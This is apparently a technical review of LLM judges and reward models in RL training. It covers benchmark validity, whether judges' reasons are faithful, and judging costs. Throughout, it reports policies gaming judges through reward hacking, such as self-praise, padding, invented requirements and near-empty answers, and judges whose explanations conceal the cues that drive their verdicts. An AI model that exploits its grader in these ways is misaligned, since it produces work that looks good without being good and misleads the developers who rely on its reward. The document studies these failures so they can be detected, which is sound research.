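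But the experts preferred the trained model's plans only 36% of the time on feasibility and 44% on clarity. The self-judge missed this problem. Its grades for cost and effort efficiency rose, while Claude's fell.

Further tests on a 4-billion-parameter policy suggest that the rubric mattered more than the judge's size. Claude marked 12.0% of rubric items as satisfied before training and 21.7% after the policy trained on its own grades. Training with a 30-billion-parameter judge raised this only to 23.3%, even with twice as many steps. Without a penalty for moving away from the starting policy, the policy trained with the larger judge reached 29.7%, but removing the goal-specific rubrics lowered that to 20.9%.

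*Self-Rewarding Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning for Open-Ended Reasoning* (Ye, Yue and colleagues, 2025) compared frozen and live self-judges on medical questions, using HealthBench's physician-written criteria. GPT-4.1 graded the results on the benchmark's hard questions. The 32-billion-parameter Qwen3 model scored 0.147 before this training and 0.446 after training with a frozen self-judge. Two runs with a live self-judge reached 0.486 and 0.500.

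The live judge's agreement with physicians did not decline during training. However, before training, the model scored its own answers at 0.288, almost twice the score GPT-4.1 gave it. The model's answers became longer and less clear with training. GPT-4.1 graded the final answers with the same kind of rubric used in training, so its scores can't measure what such rubrics leave out.

### Can judging keep up with gaming?

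Self-judging rests on the hope that a model gets better at judging a task as it gets better at doing it, and some evidence supports this. *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* finds that better reasoners tend to be better judges, especially in mathematics and coding. *StraTA* (2026) trained an agent that flags problems in its own actions. Over 50 training steps, the accuracy of its judgments, measured against GPT-5.5's, rose from 73% to 90%. But the agent's reward depended mostly on whether it completed the task, with only a small weight on self-judgment.

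Average accuracy also poorly predicts whether a judge can resist a policy that is learning to exploit it. Rentschler and Roberts' model could solve over 90% of the problems and still came to accept its own wrong answers. A simple self-rewarding loop rewards the policy for deceiving the judge but doesn't reward the judge for detecting the deception, so any improvement in judging is a side effect of training on the task. Simonds and colleagues leave open whether the ability to exploit judges grows faster than the ability to detect exploitation.

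One response is to train the model's judging as well. *Meta-Rewarding Language Models* does this by having the model judge its own judgments, but those second judgments can contain the same errors. Tasks with checkable answers provide a more independent signal.

Moonshot AI used such tasks on a large scale to train Kimi K2, an open model described in *Kimi K2* (Bai, Bao and colleagues, 2025). Mathematics, logic and coding tasks had checkable rewards. For subjective tasks such as creative writing, the model used a short set of rubrics to compare pairs of its own responses. According to *kimi K2*, an online technical summary, the part of the system that judged these responses kept changing during training, and its subjective judgments were grounded in results from checkable tasks.

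This anchor is looser than Rentschler and Roberts's, because their known answers came from the same set of problems as the rest of the training data. Learning which programs pass their tests may make a judge more careful about evidence, but it can't teach the judge to recognize a dull story. To test whether the anchor works for writing, researchers could train two copies of a model on the same writing tasks, update the judge with checkable results in only one of them, and have people compare the stories the two copies write late in training.

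## Do benchmark scores predict which judge survives optimization?

Developers often choose a judge by its benchmark score. Frick, Li and colleagues (2025), in *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF*, call a full training run the gold-standard test of a reward model but say it is prohibitively expensive. A benchmark is much cheaper and uses a fixed set of prompts, each with a better response and at least one worse response. The judge's score is the share of prompts on which it ranks the better response first.

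*RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) contains 1,865 prompts, about 70% of them from real conversations with chatbots. For most prompts, the judge must pick the one correct response out of four, so guessing would score 25%. The topics include factual accuracy, mathematics, safety and precise instructions. In the paper's results, a scalar reward model with 8 billion parameters scored highest, at 84.1. Gemini 2.5 Pro, used as an LLM judge, scored 79.5.

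### Responses outside the test

A benchmark's responses usually come from other models, while a judge used in training scores only what the policy writes. In *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025) measured how much this matters by training scalar reward models on different mixtures of preference pairs, some from a public dataset and some written by the policy they were about to train.

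| Training pairs written by the policy | Accuracy on the dataset's responses | Accuracy on the policy's responses |
|---|---|---|
| None | 76.2% | 58.7% |
| Half | 75.8% | 64.0% |
| All | 63.0% | 66.0% |

A benchmark built from the dataset would favour the first reward model. However, reward models that did well on the dataset but badly on the policy's responses trained the policy poorly and tended to cause reward hacking.

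Testing on the policy's own responses doesn't always make a reward model's accuracy a better predictor of policy quality. *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation* (Wen, Lou et al., 2024) trained ten reward models on data with different shares of the labels flipped at random, and used each in turn as the gold model for the others. With PPO, the rank correlation between a reward model's accuracy and the quality of the policy it trained was 0.61 on the original benchmark responses and 0.65 on responses from the starting policy, a difference too small to mean much. With best-of-n sampling, the correlation fell from 0.75 to 0.64. But the starting policy's responses don't include the strange text that a policy may write after hundreds of updates. Random label flips also probably produce less of the consistent bias that policies exploit.

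### Some errors do more damage

Accuracy counts every misranked pair equally. Suppose two judges each misrank 5% of pairs. One makes scattered errors, while the other errs only when the worse response contains self-praise. They get the same score, but a policy can easily exploit the second judge by adding self-praise to everything it writes.

Shang, Strauss and colleagues analysed a simplified model of training in *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (2026) to find which scoring errors matter. An error usually does no harm if the response still scores below the policy's average, because training still makes that response rarer. Errors on responses the policy rarely produces also have little effect, but the guarantee of this weakens exponentially as training gets longer, so it offers little reassurance about an exploit that appears late in a run.

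Some scoring errors even help training. If mediocre responses are much more common than excellent ones, scoring them accurately can keep the policy stuck on them for a long time, whereas scoring them too low moves it towards excellent ones sooner. Shang and colleagues saw a similar effect when they trained a 1.7-billion-parameter policy to follow two formatting rules at once. When one rule was much easier, giving half credit for each could teach the policy only the easier rule, while rewarding only full compliance could teach both. Rubrics that add up points may have the same problem, although partial credit worked better in some of the study's other tests.

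They then changed the accuracy measure to ignore errors in which all the worse responses score below the policy's average. Across 13 reward models and four policies, the new measure usually predicted training results better than ordinary accuracy did, but its correlation with those results stayed below 0.4 and was sometimes negative.

### A perfect ranking that teaches slowly

A judge can also rank every response correctly and still train a policy slowly. Accuracy depends only on the order of the scores, but the size of a training update also depends on the distances between them. Razin and colleagues measure these distances with the reward variance, the average squared distance of the scores of the policy's responses from their mean. They prove that the time needed to improve the policy by a given amount is at least proportional to the variance raised to the power −1/3, so if the variance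 is a thousand times smaller, this lower bound is ten times higher.

An invented example shows the effect. A policy is equally likely to write any of four responses to a prompt, and two judges score them:

| Response | True quality | Judge A | Judge B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 5.0 | 4 |
| 2 | 4 | 5.1 | 2 |
| 3 | 6 | 5.2 | 8 |
| 4 | 8 | 5.3 | 6 |

Judge A ranks all six pairs correctly, and Judge B only four. In the simplified model of training introduced earlier, one step changes average quality by the covariance between the judge's scores and true quality. This covariance is 0.25 for Judge A and 3 for Judge B, so average quality at first rises twelve times as fast with the less accurate judge. But Judge B gives its top score to a response with a quality of 6, so a policy trained on it for long enough will converge to that response. Training on Judge A would eventually lead the policy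 to the best response.

The result also depends on the algorithm. GRPO divides by the standard deviation of the scores, which changes the gain to 2.24 for Judge A and 1.34 for Judge B. The policy now learns faster from Judge A, but only if Judge A's scores are precise. If every score has random noise with a standard deviation of 0.5, the gains fall to about 0.49 and 1.31. If the judges can give only whole numbers, Judge A gives every response a 5 and the policy learns nothing from it. With GRPO, the gain depends on how far apart the scores are compared with the judge's noise and rounding.

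Razin and colleagues tested their theory on a 2.8-billion-parameter policy, using RLOO, an algorithm that doesn't divide by the standard deviation. A strong reward model supplied the true reward. They built a perfectly accurate judge with low variance by shrinking the gaps between the true rewards without changing their order. Training on this judge, which had a variance of 0.111, raised the true reward much more slowly than training on a reward model with 66% accuracy and a variance of 0.630. In the first couple of epochs, training on a less accurate reward model worked better than training on the true reward. With longer training, the true reward levelled off sooner under the less accurate models and sometimes fell. High variance therefore helps a policy learn faster from a judge, but it doesn't make the judge harder to exploit.

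The variance of a judge's scores also depends on the policy, because a judge may give one policy's responses clearly different scores and another's nearly identical ones. When Razin and colleagues trained several policies with four public reward models, the best reward model differed from policy to policy, which a single leaderboard can't show.

### Choosing among samples and training a policy

Small gaps between a judge's scores don't matter in best-of-n sampling, because the judge only has to rank the best response first. Benchmark scores predict well how judges perform at this task. Malik and colleagues had 113 reward models choose among 16 responses to each prompt, and the correlation between a model's benchmark score and the quality of the responses it chose was 0.87.

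The relationship between benchmark scores and policy performance was much weaker in PPO training with 17 reward models. The initial policy averaged 54.1 on nine tests. Low benchmark scores somewhat predicted poor results, but reward models that scored anywhere from 49.8 to 68.5 produced similar policies. These policies were about as good as a comparable model trained with DPO, which averaged 60.3.

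Some reward models with high benchmark scores did much worse when used to train a policy. The largest drop came when the reward model and the policy started from different models, even within the Llama family. Results also fell when the reward model was trained on different kinds of prompts than the policy. Malik and colleagues conclude that accuracy is necessary for good training but not sufficient. They advise developers to apply a high-scoring reward model's recipe to their own starting model rather than use the reward model itself. Because they report each run's best checkpoint, their results don't show which reward models would have caused a later decline.

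*Nemotron-Cascade* (2025) also reports that a higher score on the original RewardBench didn't necessarily lead to a better policy, and that susceptibility to reward hacking mattered more. With a 7-billion-parameter reward model, reward rose mainly because responses got longer, while response length stayed much more stable with a 72-billion-parameter one. By contrast, *Personalized RewardBench* (2026), which tests whether reward models can judge by individual users' preferences, claims that its scores correlate significantly better with best-of-n and PPO results than those of other benchmarks. A benchmark may therefore predict optimization results better when it is closer to the reward model's intended use.

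### Designing a benchmark around overoptimization

Kim, Kang and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation Through the Lens of Reward Overoptimization*, looked for benchmark designs that predict overoptimization. They first measured it directly, by having 14 reward models choose among up to 1,024 solutions to each mathematics problem. For each reward model, they compared the curve of true quality with the curve that a gold scorer would achieve:

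degree of overoptimization = area between the two curves / area under the gold curve

A value of 0 means the reward model chooses as well as the gold scorer. If the area under the gold curve is 10 and the area between the curves is 3, the value is 0.3. This measure predicted policy quality after PPO fairly well, but calculating it took more than 500,000 model calls per reward model. Kim and colleagues therefore tested whether any of 16 benchmark designs that needed fewer model calls could predict its value. The table gives the share of the variation in overoptimization that four of these designs explained, with one policy and with the answer key as the gold scorer.

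| Correct solutions | Wrong solutions | Variation explained |
|---|---|---|
| One, by a person | One, by an unaligned version of GPT-4 | 3% |
| One, by GPT-4o | One, by a randomly chosen model | 82% |
| One, by GPT-4o | One by GPT-4o, in three styles | 21% |
| One, by GPT-4o | Three, by randomly chosen models | 92% |

The math section of the original RewardBench follows the first design. Its human solutions averaged 219 tokens, while machine-written versions of them averaged 407, so a reward model could do well by scoring length or style instead of finding errors. Kim and colleagues recommend making correct and wrong responses as similar as possible in everything but correctness, and comparing several responses per prompt, drawn from many models.

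They also warn against choosing a benchmark only because it predicts this measure. The designs that best predicted overoptimization were not the best predictors of PPO results. One design explained about 90% of the variation in overoptimization and 74% of the variation in PPO results, while another explained more than 83% of the variation in PPO results. The main experiments covered only mathematics and reward models that don't write their verdicts, so it is unclear whether the same designs would work for LLM judges of essays or advice.

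### Reasoning judges with similar scores

The clearest failure of benchmarks for judges that write their reasons comes from Lai, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *R-Align*. They compared RRM-32B, a model specialized for judging, with Qwen3-14B, a general model less than half its size. The two had almost the same accuracy on three benchmarks:

| Judge | HelpSteer3 | RewardBench 2, in pairs | PPE-Preference |
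|---|---|---|---|
| RRM-32B | 74.7 | 88.5 | 65.1 |
| Qwen3-14B | 74.1 | 87.9 | 65.2 |

Lai and colleagues then used each judge to train Qwen3-8B with PPO. The judge compared each Qwen3-8B response with one from another model, and the reward was +1 if Qwen3-8B's response won and −1 otherwise. A response much longer than the other model's also received −1, which limited simple padding.

The reward rose steadily with both judges. But the policy trained with RRM-32B collapsed on tests of general requests, science, coding and instruction following, while the average score of the policy trained with Qwen3-14B kept improving, from 53.9 to 59.1. Lai and colleagues attribute the difference to spurious correctness, meaning that RRM-32B more often reached the right verdict for the wrong reasons. But Qwen3-14B also came from the same model family as the policy, which may have helped, as it did in Malik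 and colleagues' experiments.

Across all the judges that Lai and colleagues used for training, the correlation between benchmark accuracy and the policy's final average was only 0.22 to 0.38. A strong correlation would have been hard to find, because there were few judges and their accuracy on HelpSteer3 ranged only from about 73% to 76%. Still, developers often have to choose between judges whose scores are this close.

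A judge can also become a worse teacher as its own training continues. Raychev and colleagues saved a 4-billion-parameter reasoning judge at several points during GRPO and used the saved versions to train policies on short stories. Its agreement with the gold judge on human-written stories rose throughout:

| Training steps | 0 | 50 | 100 | 150 | 200 | 250 | 300 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
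| Accuracy | 59.7% | 61.5% | 64.5% | 68.7% | 71.5% | 79.2% | 82.3% |

The version of the judge from step 250, with 79.2% accuracy, trained a better policy than the version from step 300, with 82.3%. In the last 50 steps, the judge may have learned shortcuts that worked on human-written stories but not on the policy's stories. Raychev and colleagues didn't test this explanation, and the two versions might not finish in the same order if the runs were repeated.

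A larger difference in accuracy did predict which judge led to the higher peak gold rating, but the advantage disappeared with further training. In a separate comparison, the fully trained reasoning judge led to a higher peak than the same model without judge training, which was only about 60% accurate. But by step 460, the policy trained with the more accurate judge had fallen to 501, while the one trained with the untrained judge was at 542.

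### What to measure before training

A benchmark can still rule out weak judges. To choose among the rest, developers should measure accuracy on the policy's own outputs. People or a gold judge should rank several responses per prompt, and comparisons among the best responses should count more. In Wen and colleagues' experiments, accuracy on pairs of one high-ranked and one middling response predicted PPO results best. Scoring the same responses repeatedly also shows whether the differences between them exceed the judge's noise. The test should include responses from late in an earlier run, if available, because the starting policy may not yet write the text that exploits the judge.

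The next check is how often the judge accepts known exploits, such as near-empty answers, self-praise and invented requirements. These acceptance rates are most informative alongside how often the policy produces each exploit, since the risk of exploitation depends on both. A judge that rejects every exploit tested may still accept others.

Short trial runs can reveal other problems, provided that a gold judge scores the policy throughout. One run per judge may not be enough. In *SimHack*, Deng, Bie and Ponomareva (2026) found that, on coding tasks, the starting rate of hacking didn't by itself determine when hacking became dominant, and that the timing varied considerably between repeated runs. They used a handful of smaller runs to simulate how hacking develops, which helped them find an order of training tasks that allowed 96.6% more training before hacking became dominant.

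A trial can also be too short, because a policy's gold rating may start to fall only after hundreds of steps. In Raychev and colleagues' experiments, the gold ratings of larger policies peaked sooner with the same reasoning judge. A judge can therefore look safe for longer in a trial with a small policy than it will be with the full-sized one.

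## Do a judge's written reasons show what drives its scores?

Reading a judge's reasoning reliably catches reward hacking only if the text shows what determined the score. Research often fails to separate whether a careful person would accept the stated reasons from whether those reasons caused the verdict.

Suppose a judge always picks the longer of two medical replies, and its written reason for one choice is that the reply gives the correct dose. That is a good reason, but it didn't cause the verdict. If only the shorter reply had given the correct dose, the judge would still have picked the longer one and cited something else. Another judge might pick a reply for its bullet points and cite them, which accurately explains the verdict even though it is a bad reason.

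### Right verdicts with the wrong reasons

Lai and colleagues, who work mainly at the company StepFun, measure the quality of reasons with spurious correctness. They introduced it in February 2026 to explain why a policy collapsed when they trained it with RRM-32B but not with the equally accurate Qwen3-14B. It is the share of a judge's correct verdicts whose stated reasons don't match reference reasons:

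spurious correctness = correct verdicts with mismatched reasons / all correct verdicts

In the paper's illustration, a user has frozen during a presentation. One reply offers sympathy and tips, while the other is a lecture on the amygdala. The judge correctly prefers the first reply, but only because its bullet points are easy to scan.

Gemini 3 Pro wrote the reference reasons. For HelpSteer3, it merged comments from human annotators into one explanation. The other two benchmarks have no such comments, so Gemini was given the correct verdict and wrote a justification for it. Gemini then checked whether each judge's reasons named the points that settled the comparison. The table shows results for HelpSteer3.

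| Judge | Correct verdicts | Share of these with mismatched reasons |
|---|---|---|
| RRM-32B | 74.7% | 59.0% |
| Qwen3-14B | 74.1% | 40.0% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 76.5% | 37.9% |
| GPT-5, without extended reasoning | 77.5% | 20.5% |
| GPT-5, with extended reasoning | 76.0% | 11.7% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 78.1% | 5.6% |

Qwen3-14B gave the right verdict with matching reasons in only 44.5% of all comparisons. Extended reasoning usually lowered the rate of spurious correctness, where the verdict is right but the reasons don't match. However, it raised the rate for DeepSeek-V3.2 from 24.9% to 29.5%.

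Gemini 3 Pro's low rate is hard to interpret because it also wrote the references and graded the matches. Its rate was even lower, 1.6%, on PPE-Preference, where no human comments shaped the references. Human annotators checked 53 of the matching decisions and mostly agreed with Gemini 3 Pro (an F1 score of 0.90, where 1 is perfect), but they didn't check the references. The measure also counts a sound reason as spurious if the reference gives a different one.

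Training a judge only on verdicts can make its reasons worse. When Lai and colleagues rewarded Qwen3-14B for correct verdicts alone, its accuracy on HelpSteer3 rose from 74.1% to 75.5%, but its spurious correctness rose from 40.0% to 46.9%. Their method, R-Align, rewards the judge only if the verdict is correct and the reasons match. It raised accuracy to 76.3% and cut spurious correctness to 29.2%. To save money, they used gpt-oss-120b to check the matches during training.

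They then used the judges to train Qwen3-8B, which started with an average of 53.9 on eight tests:

| Training of the judge | Policy's average, 8B judge | Policy's average, 14B judge |
|---|---|---|
| None | 58.1 | 59.1 |
| Rewarded for verdicts | 57.6 | 59.4 |
| Rewarded for verdicts with matching reasons | 59.7 | 61.7 |

With the 14-billion-parameter judge, about two-thirds of R-Align's advantage over verdict-only training came from three chat tests graded by LLMs, so the policy may have learned preferences that those graders share. But its scores also rose by 1 to 3 points on the mathematics and science tests, which have answer keys.

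Lai and colleagues report that the share of comparisons with both a correct verdict and matching reasons predicts policy quality much better than accuracy does. On HelpSteer3, the correlation with policy quality is 0.95 for this share and 0.37 for accuracy. But much of this gap seems to come from one judge, RRM-32B. For the six judges in the table above, the correlations are about 0.90 and 0.81.

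### Matching human reasons point by point

Lai and colleagues give each explanation a single yes-or-no grade. In *Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough* (2026), Wang, Liu and colleagues, mostly from Alibaba's Qwen Team, instead had GPT-5 split the human comments in HelpSteer3 into separate points. The judge lists its five most important reasons before giving its verdict, and another model pairs these with the human points. Each reason can match only one point, so a vague remark can't get credit for several. Their measure, rationale consistency, is the average share of human points that the judge's reasons match.

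In one comparison, a user wants ads for a product called Tips, with a limit of 100 characters. Human annotators noted that the first response leaves out the product's name, uses hashtags and exceeds the limit, and that the second omits the idea of playing in advance. Like the annotators, OpenAI's o3 and o3-mini preferred the second response. The reasons o3 gave matched three of the annotators' four points, including the exceeded limit. None of the four appeared in the reasons from o3-mini, which cited the emoji and a heading that described the ads as under 100 characters, without checking their length.

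Across the whole benchmark, o3-mini was about as accurate as o3 but had only about half its rationale consistency. The best of the 19 models tested scored only about 0.4 on consistency. A perfect score isn't always possible, because a judge that gives five reasons can match at most 71% of the points if the annotators made seven. People can also prefer the same response for different reasons, so the 0.4 is hard to interpret without knowing how often two annotators make the same points.

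Training on verdicts alone lowered a judge's rationale consistency from 0.25 to 0.21. The share of its reasons that praised one response without comparing it with the other rose from 18% to 62%. Wang and colleagues then multiplied the reward for a correct verdict by a score for matching reasons, which was higher when the matches came early in the list. Consistency rose to 0.37, and one-sided praise almost disappeared. On a separate set of creative-writing comparisons, training with the combined reward raised consistency only from 0.24 to 0.25, while verdict-only training lowered it to 0.17.

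Supervising the reasons also improved the judge's verdicts. The 30-billion-parameter judge scored 82.0% on JudgeBench, compared with 75.7% after verdict-only training. A policy trained with this judge scored 69.1% on the creative-writing prompts of Arena-Hard-V2, compared with 62.0% with the verdict-only judge. The policy's higher score doesn't show that the judge was harder to exploit, since Liu and colleagues' policy did well on the same prompts by inventing rules.

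### Why matching reasons don't prove causation

A judge could choose a response for its length, then write the reasons a person would give for the same choice, and still do well on both measures. Rewarding matching reasons could even make such a judge harder to detect, by improving its explanations without changing what drives its verdicts. The accuracy gains suggest that the training changed more than the wording, but learning to write better reasons might also improve the judge's assessment in ways that don't depend on the written text.

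A judge's written reasons can be only loosely connected to its verdicts. When Wang and colleagues rewarded a judge for matching reasons but not for correct verdicts, it learned to give verdicts that were inconsistent with its own reasoning.

In *Judging the Justification*, Sun, Bai and colleagues (2026) try to tie a judge's reasons more closely to its verdict without using reference reasons. They check whether the judge's claims are true, whether they cover the important differences between the responses, and whether they support the verdict. For the last check, they assume that any criterion the judge hasn't addressed could count fully against its verdict.

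Suppose accuracy has a weight of 0.6 and clarity 0.4, and each comparison runs from −1 to 1, with positive values favouring response A. If the judge's reasons establish an accuracy advantage of at least 0.5 for A but don't mention clarity, the minimum support for A is

0.6 × 0.5 − 0.4 × 1 = −0.1

Even if all the reasons are true, A could still be the worse response. Sun and colleagues use these checks to train a judge to prefer the better-supported of two judgments with the same correct verdict. An 8-billion-parameter judge trained this way scored 76.2 on RM-Bench, compared with 73.5 when trained on verdicts alone. But a verdict can follow logically from reasons that didn't produce it. To test whether the reasons caused the verdict, researchers have to change something and see whether the verdict changes.

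### Planting a cue

Researchers can test this by planting a cue, then checking whether it changes the judge's scores and whether the judge's reasons mention it. In *The Silent Judge*, Marioriyad, Rohban and Soleymani Baghshah (2025) labelled one answer to a question as written in 2025 and the other as written in 1950, then swapped the labels. GPT-4o chose the first answer 72% of the time when it was labelled 2025 and 42% of the time when it was labelled 1950. None of its explanations mentioned the dates.

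A larger study, *The Judge Who Never Admits* (Marioriyad, Asgari and colleagues, 2026), tested six judges with labels describing a response's age, source or author. The table gives some of the most revealing results. The shift is how much more or less often a judge chose the first response after the labels were swapped.

| Judge | Labels | Task | Shift | Explanations that mention the label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
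| Claude 3 Haiku | New or old response | Stories | 71 points | 0% |
| Qwen3-235B | Educated or uneducated author | Stories | 74 points | 13% |
| Gemma 3 27B | New or old response | Factual questions | 37 points | 46% |
| Qwen3-235B | Black or white author | Factual questions | 3 points | 46% |

A cue can therefore drive verdicts without appearing in the reasons, and judges can mention a cue that barely affects their verdicts. On average, judges mentioned the labels in 10% of explanations for factual questions but only 2% for stories, where the labels shifted verdicts more. Explanations may be least informative on the open-ended tasks where developers most need LLM judges.

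However, the judges in both studies were prompted to give the verdict before the reason, so the written reason can't have caused the verdict. The results are a warning about judges that answer first and explain later, but they don't settle how judges that reason before answering behave.

The judges in *Grounded but Not Immune* investigated before giving a verdict. In one case, a judge confirmed that an agent had moved all 200 rows of a database, but failed the agent because of a false note that an expert had found the work incomplete. Such notes overturned up to 40% of a judge's correct verdicts. According to a panel of LLMs that compared the judges' reasoning with and without the note, the judge stated the correct conclusion and then overrode it in 67% of Claude Sonnet 4.6's reversals and 75% of Claude Opus 4.7's.

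In these cases, the findings didn't determine the verdict, but a reader could spot the contradiction between them. The two smaller judges more often invented evidence or stopped investigating too soon, errors that are harder to notice from the text alone. *Justice or Prejudice?* (2024) had similarly distinguished biases that judges show openly, such as favouring answers with fake citations, from biases that their stated reasoning hides.

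### Editing the reasons

A more direct test is to edit the reasons and see whether the score changes. In *Breaking the Chain*, Somov, Chaichuk and colleagues (2026) had models fill in a rubric or another structured record before answering, then edited the record and asked for the answer again. Suppose a rubric has items worth 4, 3 and 1 points, and the model marks the first two as met and gives a score of 7. If the researchers change the second item to "not met", the score should fall to 4.

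The tests covered 12 models with extended reasoning turned off. When Qwen3-32B graded chemistry answers, its score agreed with its own rubric 85% of the time, but agreed both before and after the edit only 75% of the time. In fact-checking, where the record was a list of answers to smaller questions, the figures were 85% and 50%. Across all the models, the average drop was about 18 to 23 points on three of the four benchmarks.

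An edit can also make it reasonable for a model to ignore the record, because the edited entry may contradict the original response. Somov and colleagues told models to rely on the record when the two conflicted, with mixed results. For one 8-billion-parameter model, the share of cases that agreed both before and after the edit rose from 52% to 63% in chemistry but fell from 31% to 21% in fact-checking.

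The drop almost disappeared when a program calculated the answer from the record and the model only had to pass on the entries. This supports the usual weighted sum for rubric rewards, because the judge's decisions on the criteria are then guaranteed to determine the reward. A judge that reads the whole rubric and gives one overall score offers no such guarantee. Even when a program calculates the sum, the judge's explanation for a criterion may not be what caused its decision.

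A judge that has to give both evidence and a score may do better if it gives them separately. In *Faithful or Fabricated?*, Tapwal, Kumar and Maple (2026) tested five judges with 7 to 9 billion parameters on pairs of summaries with the same content. When the judges chose directly, padding one summary shifted 4 to 11% of verdicts towards it. Asking them to consider criteria such as accuracy and fluency before choosing increased the shift to 9 to 14%.

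The shift fell to at most 2% when the judges first wrote notes with supporting quotations. They could not change these notes afterward and had to score the summaries using only them. Tapwal and colleagues tested only summaries and report no confidence intervals. Still, their results suggest that writing reasons first helps less if the judge can keep adding new ones to suit its verdict.

A judge's internal activations can contain useful information that its verdicts don't reflect. In *Opening LLM Judges*, Mukherjee and Sitaram (2026) trained small classifiers on the activations of 50 judges. On a benchmark where the worse answer looks better on the surface, the judges' verdicts agreed with human labels 45.6% of the time, compared with 84.6% for the classifiers. After the researchers removed the influence of length and other surface features, the classifiers still agreed with the labels 68.6%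 of the time.

Mukherjee and Sitaram also edited activations in 41 judges and found that this could change the verdict. They caution that neither result shows which information a judge used. Reading activations brought no advantage on two tasks where the judge scored one answer at a time against a rubric.

### Reading explanations to catch reward hacking

A bad reason in a judge's explanation is worth investigating. In one case, gpt-oss-120b's reasoning treated an invented policy as real, and in another, a small verifier's reasoning turned "{" into the number 0.3. Both showed how an exploit worked. A sensible explanation is much weaker evidence that nothing is wrong, because a feature the judge never mentions can still affect its score.

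Developers can learn more by changing the policy's responses and scoring them again than by reading the judge's explanations. Suppose they remove self-praise from 200 high-scoring responses and the average score falls from 8.1 to 7.2, while removing a neutral sentence of the same length barely changes the score. The judge is then giving about 0.9 points for self-praise, even if its explanations discuss only accuracy. This test also works on a scalar reward model, which writes no explanations.

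A judge's written reasons can help developers decide which features to test. A program can flag verdicts that contradict the judge's stated findings, and another model can track how often the reasons cite specific evidence as the policy changes. If the judge increasingly praises responses for being "comprehensive" without naming anything they contain, developers could delete padding from a sample of those responses and check whether the scores fall.

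## What reasoning judges cost in a training loop

With GRPO, the policy can't update until the judge has scored every response in the batch. A judge that reasons before each verdict therefore adds a second large writing job to every step. The amount it writes is

judge tokens per step = responses × calls per response × votes × tokens per call

A pointwise judge that gives one overall score makes one call per response, while a rubric verifier may make one per criterion. The table applies this formula to a step with 1,024 responses, using the average reasoning lengths that Liu and colleagues measured for their 8-billion-parameter judges.

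| Judge | Tokens per response | Tokens per step |
|---|---|---|
| Low effort | 43 | 44,000 |
| Medium effort | 200 | 205,000 |
| High effort | 982 | 1.0 million |
| High effort, eight votes | 7,856 | 8.0 million |

An answer-only judge writes only about a thousand tokens per step, one for each response. Both kinds of judge also read the prompts and responses, but reading is much faster than writing because a model can process all its input tokens at once, while it has to generate its output tokens one at a time.

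Comparing every pair of responses (pairwise judging) takes many more calls than scoring each response separately (pointwise judging). A group of eight responses needs eight pointwise calls but 28 pairwise calls, or 56 if the judge sees each pair in both orders. For a group of 16, the numbers are 16, 120 and 240.

Wang and colleagues, who proposed Ranking-based Reward Construction, suggest using fixed anchor responses to limit the growth in judge calls as groups get larger. Anchors save calls only in large groups. Comparing eight responses with eight anchors takes 64 calls, more than comparing every pair of responses. With 64 responses, eight anchors take 512 calls instead of 2,016. In their experiments, adding anchors brought diminishing returns, and 256 anchors sometimes worked slightly worse than fewer.

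### Measured costs

Liu and colleagues used 32 A100 GPUs for the policy and another 32 for the reasoning judge. Training for 1,200 steps took about 120 hours, or six minutes per step and 7,680 GPU-hours in total. With pairwise judging, the same number of steps would take a month, and they didn't attempt larger pairwise experiments. The GRPO stage of training the judge took another 640 to 1,280 GPU-hours, not counting the other stages, although several policies can then use the same judge.

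In other experiments, judging took a much smaller share of training time. *RollPacker* (Gao, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) timed the training of a 14-billion-parameter policy with a 7-billion-parameter judge. Writing the responses took 71% of each step, updating the policy 22%, and judging 7%. In *Beyond Repeated Sampling* (2026), judging took about 85 seconds of a 413-second step, or 21%.

The share depends partly on how much the policy writes. Responses in the *RollPacker* runs could be up to 16,000 tokens long. Liu and colleagues limited the policy to 2,048 tokens per response but allowed the judge 4,096.

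Elapsed time can also understate the extra compute a judge needs when it runs on its own hardware. *Enhancing LLM-based Search Agents via Contribution Weighted Group Relative Policy Optimization* (2026) reports that adding gpt-oss-120b as a judge lengthened training by 33%, from 8.8 to 11.7 hours. But the run with the judge used five GPUs instead of four, so GPU-hours rose by 66%.

When many judge calls run in parallel, a large increase in judging time can add much less to the length of the whole run. In the experiments by Xie and colleagues, the 8-billion-parameter generative judge used 25.0 hours of judging time, compared with 2.3 for the 1.7-billion-parameter probe. The judge wrote no reasoning, but it needed a separate call for each criterion, and the rubrics averaged about 7.5 criteria. The whole run took 11 hours and 12 minutes with the judge, 2 hours and 20 minutes longer than with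 the probe.

An unusually short running time can be a sign of reward hacking. Lyu and colleagues ran the policy and the judge on a single GPU, where 300 steps usually took 5.5 to 7 hours. When the policy learned to exploit the judge with near-empty responses, the run took only 2.7 hours.

### Judging while the policy is still writing

*RollPacker* found that the longest response in a batch was 25 to 32 times as long as the median, which left many GPUs idle while the last few responses finished. A training system can use this idle time by sending each response to the judge as soon as it is complete.

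In *SeekJudge* (2026), judging computer-operating agents during their work instead of after it cut the overhead from 18.3 to 7.9 seconds per round of interaction. Most of that overhead was time spent waiting for the judge.

Gao, Zhao and colleagues also put the judge on the same GPUs as the policy. A GPU reserved for the judge ran at only about 23% of its processing capacity because responses arrived in small batches. To make both models fit, they kept most of the judge's layers in the computer's main memory and loaded them as needed. With a 7-billion-parameter policy, their changes to the reward stage increased the overall speedup from 1.30 to 2.01 times. The training data included mathematics and code as well as judged questions, and some of this gain came from stopping slow code tests early.

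The full system reached nearly the same validation scores as ordinary training. Neither paper's timing results measure resistance to reward hacking. But changing when a judge runs doesn't change its verdicts, so there is little reason to expect these methods to make the reward easier to exploit.

ROLL Flash, the system described in *Part II* (2025), goes further by letting the policy write new responses while an update is still in progress, so some responses come from a slightly older version of the policy. *Part II* claims that this doesn't reduce performance, whereas Gao, Zhao and colleagues argue that training on outdated responses often does. That disagreement is about training stability, and the faster schedule doesn't make the judge more reliable.

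### Several criteria in one call

A verifier that checks each criterion separately reads the whole response once per criterion. With a 2,000-token response and 12 criteria, it reads 24,000 tokens of response text. Checking three criteria per call reduces this to 8,000, and checking all 12 together reduces it to 2,000. Some serving systems avoid part of this repeated work by storing the results of processing the shared text.

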